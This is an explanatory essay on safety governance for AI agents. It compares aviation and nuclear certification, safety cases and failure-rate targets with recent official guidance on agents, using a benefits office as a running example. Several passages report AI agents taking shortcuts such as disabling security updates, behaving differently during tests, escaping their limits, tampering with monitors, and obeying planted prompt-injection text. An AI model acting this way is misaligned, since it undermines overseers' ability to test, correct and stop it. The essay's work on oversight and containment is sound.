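The approvers must answer to different people. Three managers who owe their jobs to the same minister are closer to one approver than three, just as a vote among similar AI models is worth less than it seems. Approvers also need time to read what they sign and few enough orders to think about each. This is realistic for rule changes, which might number a few dozen a year, but not for 100,000 claims a day.

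Approval and oversight both failed in the recent Pentagon dispute. The department's regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence before any designation under Section 3252. Michael wrote it instead, although he was also negotiating the contract. The law required the Pentagon to tell congressional committees which milder measures it had considered and why they would not work, but it sent six identical letters that did not discuss any. Congress did not ask for more, and a judge took nearly six months to strike the designation down.

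The requirements were still useful because officials had to create a written record, and Lin relied on its gaps and dates in her ruling. A protected log at the benefits office could similarly show a court who proposed the rule and who signed it.

Legislators can also prohibit certain orders in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that people's protection from surveillance should not depend on private negotiations between a company and the military. It wants Congress to pass privacy laws. Such a law would bind every supplier and give a law-following model a clear rule to apply. But passing one takes longer than negotiating a contract, and a government with a loyal majority can repeal the law.

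The benefits office most needs safeguards that can stop a bad rule early, because an audit that finds the manager's rule in the month after the election can restore the payments but can't change the vote. The office should require the outside signature before a new rule takes effect and publish the rule two weeks before that, with an exception for urgent repairs that expires after a few days. Claimants, journalists and the opposition candidate would then have time to object. If the manager, the outside lawyer and the courts all support the order, the claims will still go unpaid, but the order will have needed the agreement of many more people than three developers.

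## How the guidelines are written, tested and enforced

No rule obliges the benefits office to keep the safeguards described so far, so it could adopt them all and drop any of them a year later. Aviation and nuclear regulators, by contrast, have turned design principles into requirements and decided what counts as proof of compliance. They can ground an aircraft or close a reactor that falls short. Governments have published a good deal of advice on AI agents since 2023, but most of it is voluntary and does not define what counts as proof.

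### From accident to rule

A safety rule often starts with an accident and reaches inspectors several steps later. The 737 MAX crashes led to one such change.

1. Accident: two aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019.
2. Investigation: American investigators criticised Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond to MCAS.
3. Requirement: in December 2020 Congress passed a law that, among other things, told the FAA to emphasise how manufacturers document failures and the time pilots take to respond.
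4. Accepted method of proof: FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) advises a manufacturer that relies on the crew to verify that the warning appears, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can act in time.
5. Inspection: the FAA reviews the evidence before it certifies a new type of aircraft.

The document in the fourth step is an advisory circular, AC 25.1309-1B, which explains how to satisfy a short, binding regulation, section 25.1309. The circular is voluntary, so a manufacturer may propose another method, but must then persuade the FAA that the method is good enough. Without something like the circular, the manufacturer and the regulator would have to argue afresh about every aircraft.

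The process can be very slow. The circular accompanied a wider change to the regulations, which FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) describes as a way to standardise safety assessments and reduce the risks of new technology. In 1998, an advisory group had raised one of the concerns behind the change, about highly integrated electronics, and another group made recommendations in 2010. Before the change, the FAA had imposed some of the requirements through exemptions, according to AIN's *FAA Updates Cert Requirements for Safety Systems* (2024).

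Inspection can also fail. The FAA had delegated much of the MAX's certification to Boeing's own employees, and FAA staff did not fully understand MCAS when they approved the aircraft.

### Prescribing a design or setting a goal

Europe's trading rules require a monitoring system to raise an alert within five seconds, which an inspector can check by timing it. The American reactor criteria mostly set goals, for example that no single failure may disable the protection system. Engineers choose how to meet each goal, and the regulator has to judge whether they have.

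In July 1988 the Piper Alpha offshore oil platform exploded, killing 167 people. Government inspectors had visited the month before, but Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, found their inspections too superficial to test whether the platform was safe. He recommended that each operator argue in a safety case that its platform was safe, instead of mainly complying with detailed regulations. Britain then moved its offshore oil industry towards this approach.

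For the benefits office, a prescriptive rule might cap changes to bank details at 300 a day. A goal might be that no stolen password can redirect more than 300 people's payments. The office could follow the rule and still lose thousands of payments to a thief who alters the payment file on its way to the bank. The goal covers that route too, but someone has to show that no other route would let a thief exceed the limit.

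The FAA normally asks manufacturers to show that a dangerous failure is sufficiently unlikely. For equipment such as emergency lighting, it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate the probabilities. This exception is a sensible precedent for AI agents, whose failures are also hard to predict. A regulator that cannot estimate how often an agent will try to delete a database can still require a 48-hour delay on deletions.

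### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

The FAA's system requires failures with worse effects to be rarer. Manufacturers first classify each "failure condition", meaning a failure or combination of failures together with its effect on the aircraft.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable frequency |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About once in 1,000 flight hours |
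| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About once in 100,000 hours |
| Hazardous | A few deaths, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About once in 10 million hours |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About once in a billion hours |

Because Boeing classed a wrongful activation of MCAS as "major" rather than "catastrophic", its safety target allowed the failure to be 10,000 times more likely.

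The one-in-a-billion figure comes from British officials' work on Concorde in the 1960s, according to the FAA. Severe accidents then happened about once every million flight hours. The officials estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, so they wanted systems to cause fewer than one severe accident every 10 million hours. Checking the total for every aircraft was impractical, so they assumed an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, one in a billion flight hours.

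These assumptions are rough, and the target is less strict than it sounds. If an airliner model has 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 60 million hours. One failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 6% chance of occurring in that time, but 100 such conditions would cause about six disasters. Most conditions are presumably well inside the limit. The FAA says the figures are not its goals for accident rates. It keeps them because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

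A low calculated probability of failure is also not enough, because the single-failure rule still applies and there are extra limits on failures that stay hidden. In one of the circular's examples, two failures would together cause a catastrophe. The first happens once in 10 million hours. The second happens four times in a million hours and can stay hidden for 1,000 hours between checks.

1. Chance of the first on a 2.5-hour flight: 2.5 × 0.0000001 = 0.00000025.
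2. Chance that the second is already present, just before a check: 1,000 × 0.000004 = 0.004.
3. Chance of both: one in a billion.

The design still fails because the chance that the hidden fault is present exceeds the limit of one in 1,000. Above that limit, too many aircraft would be flying one failure away from disaster. Checking for the fault every 250 hours would meet the limit.

The circular does not quantify human error because the FAA considers this infeasible. If a warning is recognisable and the response does not overload the crew, the analysis may treat the crew's response as successful. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system. The analysis therefore treats a pilot as either wholly reliable or no protection at all. Neither assumption would be right for the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands, though treating them as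 no protection would be much closer.

The target also does not cover attacks. The circular includes external events such as lightning and bird strikes but excludes sabotage and other intentional acts. Separate aviation documents deal with security.

### Why testing cannot prove the figure

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued in 1993 that no practical amount of testing can establish such a low failure rate. Both worked at NASA. Software does not wear out, but it meets unpredictable inputs, so its failures still look random over time. If it fails at a constant average rate λ, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is

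e^(−λt)

To be 95% confident that software fails no more than once in a billion hours, a tester needs a test so long that software failing at exactly that rate would pass it only 5% of the time.

1. Set e^(−λt) = 0.05, which gives λt = ln 20, or about 3.
2. Divide by λ: t = 3 / 0.000000001, or 3 billion hours.
3. Divide by the 8,766 hours in a year: about 340,000 years on one machine, without a single failure.

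Running 1,000 copies at once would still take about 340 years. Experience in service also accumulates too slowly. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need 1,000 years, and any significant change to the software would restart the count.

Testing would still take too long if engineers fixed faults as they appeared and predicted the final failure rate from the trend. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. If that trend continued, it would have needed 23 fixes to become reliable enough for a flight control system, and finding the last of those faults would have taken about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

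They also considered using several separately written programs. The calculation would work if the programs failed independently, but Knight and Leveson had found that such programs do not, and proving independence at such low failure rates would itself take too much testing.

The argument is weaker for slow systems, because engineers can test them much faster than they run in normal use. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a day would need a little over a year of testing, instead of a million years, if each test took a tenth of a second.

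The benefits office could similarly replay old claims. To show with 95% confidence that its software gets fewer than one claim in a million wrong, the office would have to run 3 million claims without an error, which would take about three and a half days at ten a second. But someone would have to establish the right answer to each claim, and at an hour per claim that would take one caseworker nearly 1,800 years. The result would also apply only to claims like the old ones, not to the new kinds the gang would be working on.

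### What fills the gap

Since engineers cannot measure such a rate, regulators accept other evidence, much of it about how the developer built the system. The FAA still accepts exhaustive testing for simple equipment, but for complex systems it asks for "development assurance", a planned effort to find and correct mistakes in the requirements, design and code.

The main software standard, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Someone other than the developer must check that 30 of them are met. Every requirement must trace to code and tests, and every part of the code must trace back to a requirement. Tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For example, if the benefits office refused claims from people who live abroad or have too much in savings, testers would need cases in which residence alone changed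 the result and cases in which savings alone did.

This is good evidence that the code does what the specification requires, but it does not give a failure rate or show when the specification is wrong. MCAS, for example, worked as specified, but the specification was wrong. The method also works poorly for neural networks, because their behaviour comes from millions or billions of learned numbers that nobody can trace to individual requirements. One input can run nearly every line of a network's code, so measuring how much code the tests have run shows almost nothing.

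Engineers also analyze how parts could fail. One method starts with a broken part and works out the consequences, while another starts with a disaster and works back to its possible causes. Engineers look for shared causes of failure too, such as a leak that could soak two computers in the same bay. An older system's service history helps when a new system closely resembles it in design and operating conditions. AI agents seldom resemble their predecessors that closely, since their developers may replace the underlying model every few months.

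### Safety cases

UL 4600 requires the developer of a driverless car to produce a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that the car is acceptably safe. The standard lists hazards and design issues that the developer must either address or justify leaving out, but it does not prescribe sensors or a number of test miles. It also requires an independent assessment, and the developer must track measurements in service that could show the argument is wrong.

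For the benefits office's cap on changes to bank details, a small part of a safety case might read as follows.

- Claim: a stolen password cannot redirect more than 300 people's payments in a day.
- Argument: every route to the bank details passes through one program, which stops after 300 changes.
- Evidence: a list of all the routes, including those that engineers use for repairs, and the results of trying to make 301 changes by each.

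A critic can attack this at a specific point, perhaps by finding a route missing from the list. But the developer of a safety case chooses the claim first and then looks for evidence, so they can easily argue backwards from the conclusion. Nancy Leveson, who helped run the experiment with 27 programs, made this criticism in 2011. People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and an engineer who has to show that a system is safe will usually find evidence that it is.

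The clearest example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The safety case left open more than 40% of the hazards it identified, left about 30% unclassified, and missed the serious danger of a fuel leak near a hot pipe.

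Leveson recommends trying to show that the system is unsafe instead. Her criticism is persuasive, but other methods have the same problem. Boeing's assessment of MCAS had no formal safety case, and it still relied on a convenient assumption about pilots. A written argument at least gives an outsider something to check, but the outsider must have something to gain by finding errors. For example, the benefits office could pay a team for each forged claim the team gets past the system.

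### Official advice on AI agents

In November 2023 security agencies from 18 countries, led by Britain and the United States, issued guidelines for secure AI system development, covering design, development, deployment and operation. Agents were not yet common, but the guidelines advised developers to restrict the actions an AI component can trigger, with fail-safes outside the model where necessary. Later documents have gone into much more detail.

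In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain followed with the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It contains more than a hundred recommendations, many of them versions of older principles. For example, it recommends that agents have only the privileges they need, use separate identities and be unable to change their own logs. It also recommends that operators keep earlier versions they can restore and give agents more freedom in stages.

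The most important advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent should not take a high-impact action without a person's approval, and the designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need it. By default, an uncertain agent should stop and refer the problem to a person. For moderately risky actions, the agencies suggest approval by several agents, but this may provide less protection than it seems to because models tend to make the same mistakes.

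The agencies give several reasons for this caution.

- An agent's mistake can do serious damage that is hard to reverse, such as deleting important data.
- Agents can find shortcuts. One that is told to keep a system running might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
- Some AI systems have provided false information or behaved differently during tests, which makes test results less reliable.
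- Tests of agents' security are immature, and small changes in wording can alter the results.

Until methods and standards improve, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. They also admit that agents can act faster than people can monitor them. The document still relies on human approval and does not resolve this tension, though it recommends testing whether agents can get past human reviewers.

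On 20 August 2026, after several incidents involving agents, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC asks organisations to first consider how much autonomy the work needs. Riskier agents should run in a sealed environment that blocks network connections unless someone has allowed them. A named person should be responsible for each agent's operation, and staff should be able to halt it at once, if necessary by cutting its connection to the model. The NCSC plans to replace this advice with formal guidance.

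The second Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026, has a broader list of ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including least privilege, the ability to interrupt an agent, checks while it runs, and human oversight. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of leading AI developers. By its own description, the document is a scientific consensus on research and "not a policy document". Bengio and colleagues write that the methods behind some principles are much more mature than others, and that those for systems of several agents are among the least settled. But they add that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

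### The October 2026 incident practices

On 16 October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. This is the closest official document to the reactor rules. Its title uses the term "super intelligence" because an executive order requires agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

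The document concerns agents that break out of their limits without being told to. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, it advises developers to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. Developers should keep monitors and logs out of an agent's reach, automatically shut down an agent that misbehaves, and pause similar ones. People should then verify the key facts and cross-check them with models from a different family.

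The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices also call for shutdown policies that cover a monitor failing or being tampered with. This resembles the reactor criterion that a protection system must fail into a safe state. Before restarting, the developer should check that the controls work and would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. Senior leaders must be satisfied with the risk before the work starts or resumes.

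Software therefore makes the urgent decision to stop, and people decide whether to restart, when there is time to think. NIST had reason to divide the work this way, because participants at its May workshop warned that agents' failures may unfold faster than people can respond, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports.

Critics object that the document tells AI developers to notify outside victims of an incident but gives those victims little help. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 incidents that four AI developers disclosed between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party, such as the website of Australia's Medicare system.

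Notification can come too late to be useful. OpenAI told Australia about its breach after 84 days, and Google took about four months to confirm one that affected three companies. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. With that limit, Australia would have had six days left to save the relevant records, and the three companies might have had none.

The second objection is that the document's definition of a "control incident" excludes actions caused by prompt injection, because an agent that obeys an attacker's planted text counts as following instructions. The third is that the recommended monitoring covers the model, the software around it, the computer and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts on other companies' systems.

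Mitiga sells security services to such companies, but the first and third objections are convincing. The second is less serious, since ordinary security rules already cover attacks by outsiders. It would matter if a developer delayed shutting down an agent to find out whether it had received planted instructions. The agent does the same damage either way, and finding the cause may take days. NIST plans further guidance on agents and is considering adding a separate part on misuse and malfunction to its main incident guide.

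### The EU AI Act

If the benefits office is in the EU, the EU's AI Act is the only one of these AI documents that will bind it. Under the Act, an AI system is high-risk if a public authority uses it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits.

Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it in a safe state. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks and degree of autonomy. A person does not have to approve each decision, except when a system identifies people remotely from features such as their faces. In that case, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although some police and border uses may be exempt.

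Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems. These systems must be as resilient as possible to faults, for example through backups or fail-safe plans. They must also resist attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article does not set a failure rate or the time within which a system must stop.

European standards bodies are supposed to supply that detail in technical standards, much as the FAA's circular does for aircraft. A developer that follows an approved standard will be presumed to comply. The standards were late, which was one reason the EU agreed in 2026 to postpone these obligations, originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as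 lifts.

Enforcement may also be milder than in aviation. Most developers of systems for the listed uses will assess their own compliance. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides to what extent its public authorities can be fined. In the meantime, claimants in the EU must rely mainly on other laws, such as the data protection rule on fully automated decisions.

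### Do the guidelines return decisions to a person?

The six agencies leave approval of high-impact actions to a human, whereas the reactor rules specify what must work without a human approver. The table shows how far the other documents follow this pattern.

| Document | Who must follow it | What they must show | What happens if nobody can review in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| International guidelines, 2023 | Nobody | Nothing | Limits and fail-safes outside the model restrict its actions |
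| Six agencies, May 2026 | Nobody | Nothing | High-impact actions wait for a person |
| Singapore Consensus, July 2026 | Nobody | Nothing | Lists checks during operation and interruption as principles |
| UK NCSC, August 2026 | Nobody | Nothing | A sealed environment contains the agent until staff halt it |
| NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026 | Nobody | Nothing to a regulator, but leaders should accept the risk and staff should test controls before a restart | Software shuts the agent down and pauses similar ones |
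| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Developers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | That the system meets the requirements, usually by self-assessment | The system must tolerate faults and attacks, but people must still be able to oversee it |
| US reactor criteria, 1971 | Reactor owners | A safety analysis that the regulator accepts | Automatic protection shuts the reactor down despite any single failure |

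The pattern holds fully only for the six agencies. The NCSC and the AI Act call for a person who can intervene (a human on the loop), and the October practices put automatic shutdown first. Even the six agencies recommend some protections that need no reviewer, such as automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

A larger difference is that the reactor criteria and Britain's 30-minute rule set a performance standard for the automatic part, while none of the AI documents does. An AI developer could follow the October practices and still have a shutdown that takes ten minutes or depends on the same server as the agent.

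The agencies have a reasonable excuse for relying on human approval. Reactor engineers know which quantities to measure and how to shut a reactor down, but guidance that has to cover every possible use of an agent cannot specify a safe state for all of them. Human approval can be applied to any use, at least in theory. Requiring it also keeps organisations from giving agents work that nobody yet knows how to make safe.

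For the benefits office, however, following this advice means either hiring reviewers or not using an agent. If every refusal counts as high-impact, the office has 20,000 a day to approve. At five minutes each, that would take 208 caseworkers, and the experiments on human reviewers suggest these caseworkers would miss many of the errors.

A regulator that deals only with benefits could be more specific. It could require that nobody can alter both the payments and the log with a single stolen password, that the office prove this every month on the live system, and that existing claimants keep receiving their money for 60 hours if the software fails on a Friday evening.

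Companies may have reason to follow voluntary advice even when no regulator enforces it. National Law Review predicts that the October practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, and that their definitions will appear in contracts and insurers' questionnaires. A company that ignored the practices might then have to explain why in court. But a court would consider the question only after the damage was done and someone had sued, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy the FAA before its planes carry passengers.
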